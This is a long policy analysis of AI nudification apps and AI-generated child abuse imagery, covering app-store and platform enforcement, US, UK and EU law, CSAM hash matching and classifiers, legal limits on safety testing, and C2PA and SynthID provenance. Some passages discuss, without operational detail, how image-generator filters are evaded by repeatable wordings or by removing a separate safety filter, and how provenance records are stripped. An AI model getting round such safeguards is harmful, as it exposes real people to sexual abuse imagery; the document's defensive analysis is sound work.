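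Engadget also reports that people had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times and spent more than $117 million on them. Those totals cover every use of the apps, so they do not show how much people spent on nudification. They also seem unstable, since Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026) reports that the project put downloads at 483 million in April. A running total can fall only if the researchers count different apps or revise their method.

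The April investigation, Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026), focused on how autocomplete suggestions and advertisements in the stores led users to the apps. Nearly 40% of the top results for three obvious search terms were apps that could undress women, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026). Apple then removed 15 of the apps and contacted the developers of six others, Shopifreaks reports. ISD ran its own searches before and after.

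| Date | Who looked | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Offlimits | Apps made specifically for nude pictures | None |
| January 2026 | Tech Transparency Project | Any app that could easily make them | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple |
| March 2026 | ISD | Apps that common search terms brought up | Easy to find in both stores |
| April 2026 | Tech Transparency Project | Top results for three search terms | Nearly 40% could undress women |
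| June 2026 | ISD | The same terms as in March | No such apps appeared |

The change between March and June is the best evidence that pressure on intermediaries works. The apps had become harder to find, but they may not have been removed, since a store can hide an app from certain searches and still let people install it from a direct link. Repeating the January test, uploading photographs to each app, would show how many remained.

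The project suggests that the stores were slow to act because they take a share of the revenue. At a 30% commission, they would have received about $35 million of the apps' $117 million lifetime revenue, a trivial sum for either company. Careless screening is at least as likely an explanation, and it would be easier to fix.

### Lawsuits, advertisements and traffic

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. Marsh notes that Meta later sued one provider for advertising on its platforms and blocked searches for terms such as "nudify".

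Advertisements continued to appear. ISD found more than 600 identical ones that ran on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools that Meta had run since September 10, 2025. Blocking search terms doesn't stop advertisements, which reach people who haven't searched for anything. Meta could have compared new advertisements with ones it had already removed, which would at least have caught the identical copies.

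Traffic did not fall either. Indicator found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Without the lawsuits, traffic might have grown faster, and some smaller sites may have closed. A year later, the ten most popular sites drew 38 million visits in a month, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This makes a large decline unlikely, but it does not show that traffic nearly quadrupled, because the two lists of sites differ.

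Italy has used privacy law against Clothoff, a well-known nudification service. In October 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered Clothoff to stop processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). The order took effect immediately, but it covers only the data of users in Italy, and someone in another country could still upload an Italian woman's photograph.

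### Forty-eight hours in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images on request. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists websites, apps, social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming services among the platforms the Act may cover.

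Under the Take It Down Act, each platform must give the person in a picture a way to report it. Her request must identify the picture and state that she did not consent to its publication. Once the platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the picture and any identical copies, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. If it fails, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) lists civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

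The search for copies is the least certain part. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find them, but that it is unclear what this means. A platform could compare exact file fingerprints, which a user can defeat by slightly resizing the picture, or use a method that tolerates small changes.

Enforcement started quickly. The FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on May 11 to remind them of the deadline, and on May 20 it warned a dozen unnamed companies that they appeared to be breaking the law. Federal prosecutors in New York announced the arrest of two people under the Act. The public can't judge from these actions how well the 48-hour rule works. It would need to know how many valid requests platforms receive, what share they meet in time and how often the same picture comes back. The FTC tells platforms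 to give each request a tracking number, so the companies should already have most of these figures.

The takedown duty also has little effect on nudification services. They deliver the picture privately to the customer who ordered it, so there is usually no public post to remove. The victim can act only after somebody shares the picture and she finds out.

### Britain's rules and the fingerprints behind them

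Britain is acting against both the spread of the images and the supply of the tools. Shultz and colleagues write that the country's new rules, like the American ones, require removal within 48 hours. On September 9, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks to prepare safeguards against the spread of unlawful intimate images, including deepfakes. Digital Watch reports that the government wants a single report from a victim to make every platform remove the image and block new uploads.

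Hash matching lets platforms check uploads for a picture without the victim having to send it to every company. The victim selects the picture on her phone, and software on the phone computes a fingerprint, a short string of ones and zeros that describes the picture's rough pattern of light and dark. Only the fingerprint leaves the phone. Participating platforms compute the same kind of fingerprint for each upload and compare it with the list of fingerprints from victims. StopNCII.org, a British service for adults, works this way.

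Suppose each fingerprint has 256 digits and a platform treats two pictures as the same if at most 31 digits differ. If the digits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of them, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{256\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=8$$

The threshold is 12 standard deviations below that average, so accidental matches would be extraordinarily rare if the digits were as random as coin tosses. Real pictures are less random, and simple ones with plain backgrounds match by accident more often. Resizing or compressing a picture typically changes only a few digits, so the platform still recognises it. Mirroring or heavy cropping can change enough digits to prevent a match.

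An expert can confirm by looking at a picture that it is child sexual abuse material and belongs on a hash list. A picture of an adult doesn't show whether she agreed to its publication, so the list depends on her report, and a platform that wants to catch false reports has to look at the matching picture. Hash matching can keep that picture from spreading, but it can't detect a new nude made from a different photograph of the same woman, which a customer with ten photographs and ten dollars can produce.

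Parliament created new offences of making or supplying nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on October 15, gives police guidance on them. The offences should be easiest to enforce against people in Britain. Ministers plan guidance on having internet providers block sites whose operators are elsewhere and refuse to comply. ISD's figures from April 1, 2026 provide a baseline for judging the effect of these measures. On that date, 163 of the 181 sites ISD examined appeared to be accessible from the UK, and only two of those checked whether users were adults.

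### What the EU prohibits

A new prohibition in the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It has applied since December 2, 2026, and aims to stop people from making these images. The EU has no fixed deadline for removing them.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a test for providers, the companies that offer the systems. The ban applies if a system's intended purpose is to make such images. It also applies if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct observed or reported misuse.

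According to the introduction to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safeguard is reasonable if it suits the specific system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the images or sufficiently reduces their likelihood, even when users try to get around it in foreseeable ways. Examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, detecting abuse and responding to complaints.

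A service meant to make nude pictures of real people can stay legal only if everyone depicted consents, and it is legally expected to collect and demonstrate that consent reliably. A box the customer ticks on the depicted person's behalf can hardly meet that standard.

The law also prohibits deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, from deliberately making these images with one. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that this covers anyone who does so. However, the AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a pupil who makes such an image of a classmate would probably fall under criminal law instead.

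National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the prohibition. Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky points out, it is the lower of the two, and many nudification services are probably small. A service with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order that took it offline or cut off its payments would threaten it much more.

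### The first day of the ban

On December 2, Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested the ten most popular nudification sites. Nine were still accessible from at least two EU countries, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to avoid harming anyone. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that eight sites removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a box to confirm consent. The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

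This baseline is little evidence of what the ban will achieve, because regulators had had less than a day to enforce it. Not all EU countries were ready to do so. The Austrian Greens pointed out that Austria had still not named a responsible authority (Grüne (2026)). The EU accounted for just over 6 million of the ten sites' 38 million visits in October, so even perfect enforcement would directly affect only about a sixth of their traffic.

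The Commission first put pressure on intermediaries, using the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps spreading. This is a sensible place to start, since Google, Apple and Meta all have offices in the EU and fear fines, and the two app stores have shown they can make apps hard to find within months. Shultz and colleagues would go further and give app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve.

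### An editor that blocks most requests

The sites in the audit are easy cases, but it is harder to decide whether a general-purpose photo editor breaks the law if it blocks most requests to undress people. Suppose an editor handles 10 million requests a day, of which 5,000 ask it to undress a real person. If it blocks 96% of these, the other 200 still produce a nude picture.

Undressing people is not the editor's purpose, so the second branch of the test applies. The pictures are clearly foreseeable after what happened with Grok. Whether they are reproducible depends on how the filter fails. If every attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, a user needs 17 attempts for an even chance of one picture, and by then the provider has a conspicuous record of refusals. But the same 200 failures might all come from one veiled wording that works every time. The pictures would then be far easier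 to reproduce, even though the filter's recall is the same, because anyone who learned the wording would get one on the first try.

The provider also has to show that its safeguards match the state of the art, so a 96% block rate would look weak if competitors reached 99% on the same prompts. Those prompts must include attempts to get round the filter, because the law takes foreseeable circumvention into account. When a victim or researcher reports a wording that gets past the filter, the provider has to fix the flaw.

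An image editor with scattered failures, results as good as its best competitors' and a working complaints process would probably pass, even with 200 victims a day. An editor whose maker knew about the veiled wording and let it keep working for a month would probably fail. A court might read the law more strictly and decide that 73,000 pictures a year is not reliable prevention, because the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images. The softer phrase about sufficiently reducing their likelihood appears only in the introduction, which guides courts but can't override the article.

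The prohibition would not apply if the editor put people in bikinis instead, because it covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures that researchers counted in January would therefore fall outside it. This limit protects clothes shops that let customers try on swimwear, but it does not protect someone whose colleagues share a fake bikini picture of them.

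### Vague rules, wrongful removals and displacement

Developers can't tell in advance whether their filters are good enough. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, so companies must comply before the guidelines are final. A fixed figure such as 99% would be clearer, but it would go out of date and be easy to manipulate, because recall depends on the prompts in the test. OpenAI's failure rate, for example, jumped after it changed its testing method. The flexible standard is the better choice, but the Commission should specify in the final guidelines how to test a filter and how quickly a provider must fix a reported gap.

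Takedown duties also put lawful pictures at risk, because a platform that has 48 hours to decide and faces a penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up will tend to remove whatever people report. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove pictures in good faith, even lawful ones, and doesn't require them to offer an appeal. Someone could use it to take down an adult performer's own work or an embarrassing but legal photograph of a politician. But wrongly leaving a picture up does more harm than wrongly removing one, since a platform can restore a lawful picture a week later but can't undo a week in which a victim's classmates shared a fake nude. That justifies removing first, provided that the person who posted the picture can appeal afterwards, which Congress should have required.

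The third worry is that users will move to models they can run themselves. Many will not have to download one, because Hugging Face hosts small web apps, called Spaces, that run models on remote servers and can be used from a browser. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics found only 3% of the Spaces it audited moderated their own output, although Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual images made without consent. Because these apps run on a company's computers, their host can test them and shut them down, as an app store can.

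Downloaded models are harder to control. Under the law, which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the model, and pictures that require significant technical modification of the model don't count. It is unclear whether deleting a separate filter, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion, is a significant modification. If it isn't, a developer who relies on such a filter alone may be breaking the law, which would be a strong reason to build safeguards into the weights.

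Even so, the ban could prevent a good deal of abuse without stopping the most determined users. Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some skill, while using a nudification site takes only a photograph and a few clicks. Nobody knows how many customers would make the extra effort. Researchers could find out by comparing any fall in visits to the ten sites over the coming year with changes in the use of Spaces and in downloads of models suited to nudification.

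## Child sexual abuse imagery: detection, reporting and legal testing

Possessing child sexual abuse material was a crime in most countries long before the EU's ban, so companies, charities and police already had a system for finding it. That system works best on pictures somebody has seen before, but an image generator normally makes a new picture each time.

### From an upload to an investigation

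Runway, which sells its own image and video generators, uses a typical sequence of checks. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes that the company compares every upload with lists of hashes (fingerprints) of known CSAM. A classifier looks for abuse images not on any list, and other classifiers look for attempts to create such images. Staff review whatever the software flags and report confirmed CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that runs the national CyberTipline. NCMEC makes each report available to the appropriate police force, which decides whether to investigate.

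The matching works much as it does for intimate images of adults, except that the lists come mainly from investigators rather than victims. Britain's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files that police have found. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that software can check a phone against the database in about 15 seconds, but that the scan misses any image not yet added.

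Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated image until an analyst has found it, confirmed that it is illegal and added its hash to a list. Platforms can then block copies of that image, but running the same prompt again produces a new one with a different hash. Hash matching is more useful for checking uploads to a generator, because some people upload known abuse images to alter them.

Classifiers fill part of this gap by estimating from an image's content how likely it is to be CSAM. Some developers train them on real abuse images, under strict controls. Others instead combine signals such as a person's apparent age and the presence of nudity. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that training on real material helps a classifier recognise abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

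### What the tipline figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 increase came from one company searching its own training data.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, reported by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
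| CSAM in training data, reported by others | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and adding a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to say what | Over 133,000 |

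Only the 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing such material, about one report in 200, are clearly about finished AI-generated images. Some of the altered files and unexplained cases probably also involve such images. Uploads may be so prominent partly because hash matching makes known images easy to detect.

NCMEC's reporting form caused confusion because it had a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for anything from a text prompt to a picture in a training set. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, and news coverage treated them as reports of AI-generated images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, OpenAI 75,000, and everyone else about 30,000. Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

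Amazon had compared its training data with hashes of known CSAM, using a deliberately loose threshold that it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Even a tiny error rate produces many false positives in a search this large. For example, comparing a billion images with ten million hashes takes $10^{16}$ comparisons, so one accidental match per 100 billion comparisons would produce 100,000 false positives.

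NCMEC could not check the matches because Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them. NCMEC says Amazon chose not to give details. Amazon was right to search, given what researchers had found in LAION-5B, but its warning did not make the reports more useful. Human review of even a random sample would have revealed the false-positive problem early.

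Companies also often fail to identify AI-generated images in their reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies labelled about 11,000. Pfefferkorn reports that NCMEC is developing a more detailed reporting system, which will take several years. The system will help only if companies provide the additional details.

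Runway submitted 516 reports in 2025, or about ten a week, few enough for people to review each case. OpenAI sent about 145 times as many AI-related reports in six months. These counts can't establish which service is safer, because OpenAI has far more users and Runway does not say how many items it reviewed. Runway's total also covers all confirmed CSAM, so it may include uploaded photographs that were not AI-generated.

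ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that a few companies submit the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It expects the number of reports to rise as more companies get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. A report also does not correspond to one image, so the tipline's totals can't be compared with counts of images, such as the estimate for Grok.

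The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Excluding Amazon's submissions, about 2% were connected with AI.

### Three growth rates for the same year

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for CSAM and works to have it removed, counts material that its analysts have assessed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports containing such material, which rose from 193 to 491. The number of files grew more slowly than the number of reports because the average report contained fewer files, down from about 36 to 16.

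The third increase in the British factsheet is 26,385%, for AI-generated videos. The IWF found 3,443 of them in 2025, so it must have found 13 in 2024. If the overall total includes these videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600. People may not have made fewer, since the IWF can count only what it finds. The rise in videos is probably real, because the quality of AI-generated video improved dramatically over the same period.

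None of these figures is a count of children. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. Reports to Report Remove, a British service that young people use to report sexual images of themselves, come closer to such a count. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

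Many victims never contact a hotline. In a survey by Thorn, an American child protection nonprofit, one teenager in 17 reported being the victim of a deepfake nude (Thorn, *Protect your AI model from misuse*, 2025). Repeating such a survey every year with the same questions would show the trend better than tipline reports, which also change whenever a company improves its detection.

### OpenAI's classifier

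When police receive a new abuse image, they try to identify the child and find out whether the abuse is still going on. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack, and generated images add to the number that investigators must search through. Even when the child in a generated image does not exist, investigators can spend days studying the furniture and wall sockets for clues to the child's location.

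On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM and gives a separate signal if the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has such a signal (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier. Approved organisations can use it for free, but they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software Coop provides both, so a company with no safety team would not have to build these systems itself.

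OpenAI evaluated the new classifier on pictures uploaded by users and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers would then have fewer images to check, which matters because looking at this material can damage their mental health.

Three companies that tried the classifier early measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

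The classifier is much less reliable at detecting abuse images of Black children. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A company that relied on this signal alone would protect Black children far less than others. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

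According to ROOST, the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Both weaknesses matter for AI-generated material. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that depictions of children aged two or under rose from five in 2024 to 92 in 2025, and the number of videos has grown even faster.

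*OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes how the signal for AI-generated images could help police put cases with real victims first. But suppose a tipline receives 9,000 new photographs of real abuse and 1,000 generated images, and the signal is right 95% of the time for both. It would label 1,400 images as generated, and 450 of those, nearly a third, would be photographs of real children. If police set all 1,400 aside, some of those children might remain in danger.

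A child may be at risk even when an image is correctly labelled as AI-generated. NCMEC says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. A man who makes sexual images of his niece may also be abusing her. Police can use the label to decide which cases to examine first, but they should not close a case because of it.

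### When a safety test is a crime

The obvious way to test whether a generator can make CSAM is to prompt it for some, but in many countries a tester who succeeds commits a crime. PublicTechnology reported in November 2025 that developers could be liable under British law for creating and possessing such images even when testing a model's safety. Runway says it tests its models only "to the extent legally permissible".

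Developers can still run partial tests, such as sending prohibited requests to a prompt filter with the generator disconnected so no picture is made. They can also check whether a model draws adult nudity and whether it draws children, because Thorn warns that some models can combine the two even if their training data contained no abuse images. But neither test measures how often the complete system produces an illegal picture. A test for CSAM equivalent to OpenAI's April test of its filters would mean making hundreds of illegal images.

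Britain has decided to create a legal exception that would let technology companies and child safety charities become "authorised testers" and examine models before release, according to BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (November 2025). Government amendments extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

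The resulting law received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but only some of it came into force on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The law lets ministers authorise testers through regulations. Until regulations take effect, developers have no more protection than before.

The same law bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) covers programs, electronic information and services, which should include the small add-ons that people train to imitate a particular child. The factsheet mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named abuse victims. A hosting site does not commit the offence if it didn't know about such a model when a user uploaded it and removed the model promptly after finding out. In August 2026 the official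 text still marked this offence as not in force.

The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who adapt models for abuse. A general-purpose generator falls outside it even if it can produce CSAM, so testing such models before release is especially important. The scheme as announced allows companies to test but does not require them to.

Authorised testing creates new illegal images, which could leak, and some may resemble real children. Ministers can reduce the risk by authorising few organisations and requiring them to delete the images once they have recorded the results. The case for accepting the remaining risk is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

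The United States faces the same conflict. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* urges state legislatures to make clear that their laws cover AI-generated and digitally altered images, while encouraging safety work by responsible providers. Broader definitions also cover more of what a safety tester might produce, so states that adopt them should also protect authorised testers. A defence in state law alone would not be enough, because federal law also prohibits CSAM.

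### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai, committed to child safety principles. Thorn led the work with All Tech Is Human, a responsible technology nonprofit. xAI and Midjourney were not among the ten.

The principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance. During development, companies should remove CSAM from training data, report it, and test repeatedly for abuse. They should also deal with the risk of training a model on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. In a later checklist, Thorn tells providers to check prompts, uploads and output, and to vet other people's models before hosting them. It also calls on platforms to remove models built to make CSAM or to undress children.

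The companies involved have a mixed record. Civitai seems to have enforced its rule against photorealistic depictions of minors. Hugging Face helped write the 2024 paper, but few of the small apps that AI Forensics audited on its platform moderated their own output.

Companies usually give more detail about their safeguards than about how well these work. Runway describes measures for each of the same three stages, but the only result it gives is the 516 reports. To show whether its safeguards are improving, a company would also have to publish, every year and with the same definitions, how many suspected images it removed from its training data, what share of flagged uploads its reviewers confirmed, and how often lawful tests got past its filters.

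OpenAI came closer to this by publishing its classifier's model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues note that fear of criticism or legal liability discourages companies from publishing such results. OpenAI can now be criticized for the 61.3% figure, while a competitor with a worse classifier can avoid criticism by publishing nothing. Large customers could put pressure on such companies by refusing to buy a classifier without a model card.

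## Watermarks and provenance records: SynthID and C2PA

OpenAI's abuse classifier estimates from an image's appearance whether AI made it. An image generator can make such estimates less necessary by attaching a provenance record to the file or hiding a watermark in the pixels. C2PA is the main standard for provenance records, and SynthID is Google's watermark.

### A signed record in the file

C2PA is a standard for provenance records, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes it. When a generator that uses C2PA makes an image, its software writes several statements, called assertions, such as that an AI model made the image. One assertion contains a hash of the image data. Unlike the fingerprints that platforms use to find known abuse images, this hash changes completely if even one pixel changes.

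The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret key. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines a manifest as the assertions, claim and signature together. Because signing takes some work, C2PA recommends making a manifest only at significant moments, such as when a tool creates a picture or exports an edited one.

Anyone with suitable software can check the result. The software finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the signer's credentials are still valid. Next, it checks the assertions and the records of any earlier pictures used to make this one. Finally, it recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the signed one. If someone has painted a body into the flooded street without updating the record, the two hashes differ.

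A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its statements are true, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a computer screen.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot usually lacks it because the phone creates a new file from what is on the display. Platforms often make a smaller copy of an uploaded picture and discard the attached data. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. C2PA can therefore reveal that someone changed a picture if the old record is still attached, but it can't distinguish a picture that lost its record from one that never had one.

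### A signal in the pixels

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built a watermark that it had already applied to more than ten billion images and video frames.

Google trained two neural networks together. The encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and the decoder judges whether a picture contains those changes. During training, a program alters marked and unmarked pictures at random, for instance by cropping or compressing them, before the decoder sees them. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ that solve

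$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random alteration and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark and the second for finding one that isn't there. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked copy below a limit $\epsilon$. A higher limit would make the mark easier to find but also easier to see.

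The watermark can also carry a message, called a payload, which might identify the product that made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can carry 136 bits. A longer payload is harder to hide and to recover, so the designers have to balance its length against the watermark's invisibility and resistance to damage.

Other researchers have built marks into the generation process. Google adds its mark afterwards because it has many generators and wants one detector to work for all of them, but this means the encoder slightly alters every picture. To test whether people noticed the changes, Google showed raters 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without marks, and collected 10,000 ratings for each of several watermarking methods. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. Drawings, logos and black-and-white pictures were among the difficult cases because they have few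 places to hide a signal.

### How much damage the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested detection on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations, applied at random strengths and at the greatest strength they considered reasonable. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average under the strongest alterations. Meta's WAM was the strongest rival method overall.

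| Alteration | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Changes of shape or position, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several alterations combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

On these figures, ordinary handling would rarely destroy the watermark. But Google ran the tests itself, using the partner version of SynthID rather than the one in its own products, and it ran competing watermarks at their default settings. The tests also covered only the kinds of changes people make without trying to remove a watermark.

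The payload, the message encoded in the watermark, is more easily damaged than the watermark itself. After random alterations to the image, the decoder read 99.59% of the payload's 136 bits correctly, an average error of about half a bit. After the harshest combinations of alterations, it read 89.46% correctly, an average error of about 14 bits. A detector may then find Google's watermark in a picture but be unable to identify the product or customer it came from, unless the payload includes spare bits for correcting errors.

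A false positive rate of 0.1% is acceptable in a laboratory comparison, but at that rate a large platform would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked photographs. A live service can set a stricter threshold, or give no verdict on scores in a middle range. Google compares a picture's score with the scores of many pictures known to be unmarked. If none of $n$ such pictures scores as high, the estimated chance of a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$, so an estimate of one in a million requires about a million comparison pictures.

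### The price of tolerating damage

A simpler watermark makes the choice of threshold easier to see. Suppose that every marked picture contains the same 32-bit code, and that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked picture are like coin tosses. If all the bits must match, an unmarked picture passes by chance once in $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. If the detector tolerates up to $t$ wrong bits, the chance is

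$$\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{32}{k}$$

because the sum counts all the patterns that are close enough to the code. With $t=4$, there are 41,449 such patterns, and an unmarked picture passes once in about 104,000.

The table's last column assumes that each bit of a marked picture has a 10% chance of damage, close to the rate Google measured after the harshest combinations.

| Wrong bits tolerated | Unmarked pictures that pass, per billion | Marked pictures recognised |
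|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 2 | 123 | 37% |
| 4 | 9,700 | 79% |
| 6 | 268,000 | 96% |
| 8 | 3.5 million | 99.7% |

Each of those false matches could be a genuine photograph that a platform labels as AI-generated. A risk of one in 104,000 hardly matters to a fact-checker with one suspicious picture, but a platform that scans a billion pictures a day would wrongly flag about 9,700 of them, and some might show real crimes.

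A longer code makes this much less of a problem. With 136 known bits, a detector could tolerate about 42 wrong ones, nearly a third, and still wrongly flag fewer than one in 104,000 unmarked pictures. But the detector must be given the code to look for. If 1,000 companies each had their own 32-bit code and the detector accepted any of them with up to four errors, it would wrongly flag nearly one in 100 unmarked pictures. SynthID avoids this by detecting the watermark separately from reading its payload.

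Real bits also don't behave exactly like coin tosses, as Gowal and colleagues point out, so Google sets its threshold using real pictures rather than this formula.

### A fake voter in California

On June 5, 2026, people began sharing a picture of a blue-haired person holding several folded papers in front of a ballot box. Posts on X, Facebook and Threads called it evidence of fraud in California's primary election. Tuquero (2026) uploaded the picture to Google's chatbot Gemini for a PolitiFact fact-check, *Image of a blue-haired person does not show 'California voter' committing fraud*. Gemini replied that the picture had been "edited or generated with Google AI".

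The hidden watermark had survived being shared on social media, and it provided better evidence than the picture's appearance could. But anyone who looked closely could have become suspicious without a detector, because Gemini's logo was still visible in the bottom right corner and the lettering on the ballot box was warped and misspelled. The watermark would have mattered more if someone had cropped out the logo, especially as newer generators make fewer spelling mistakes.

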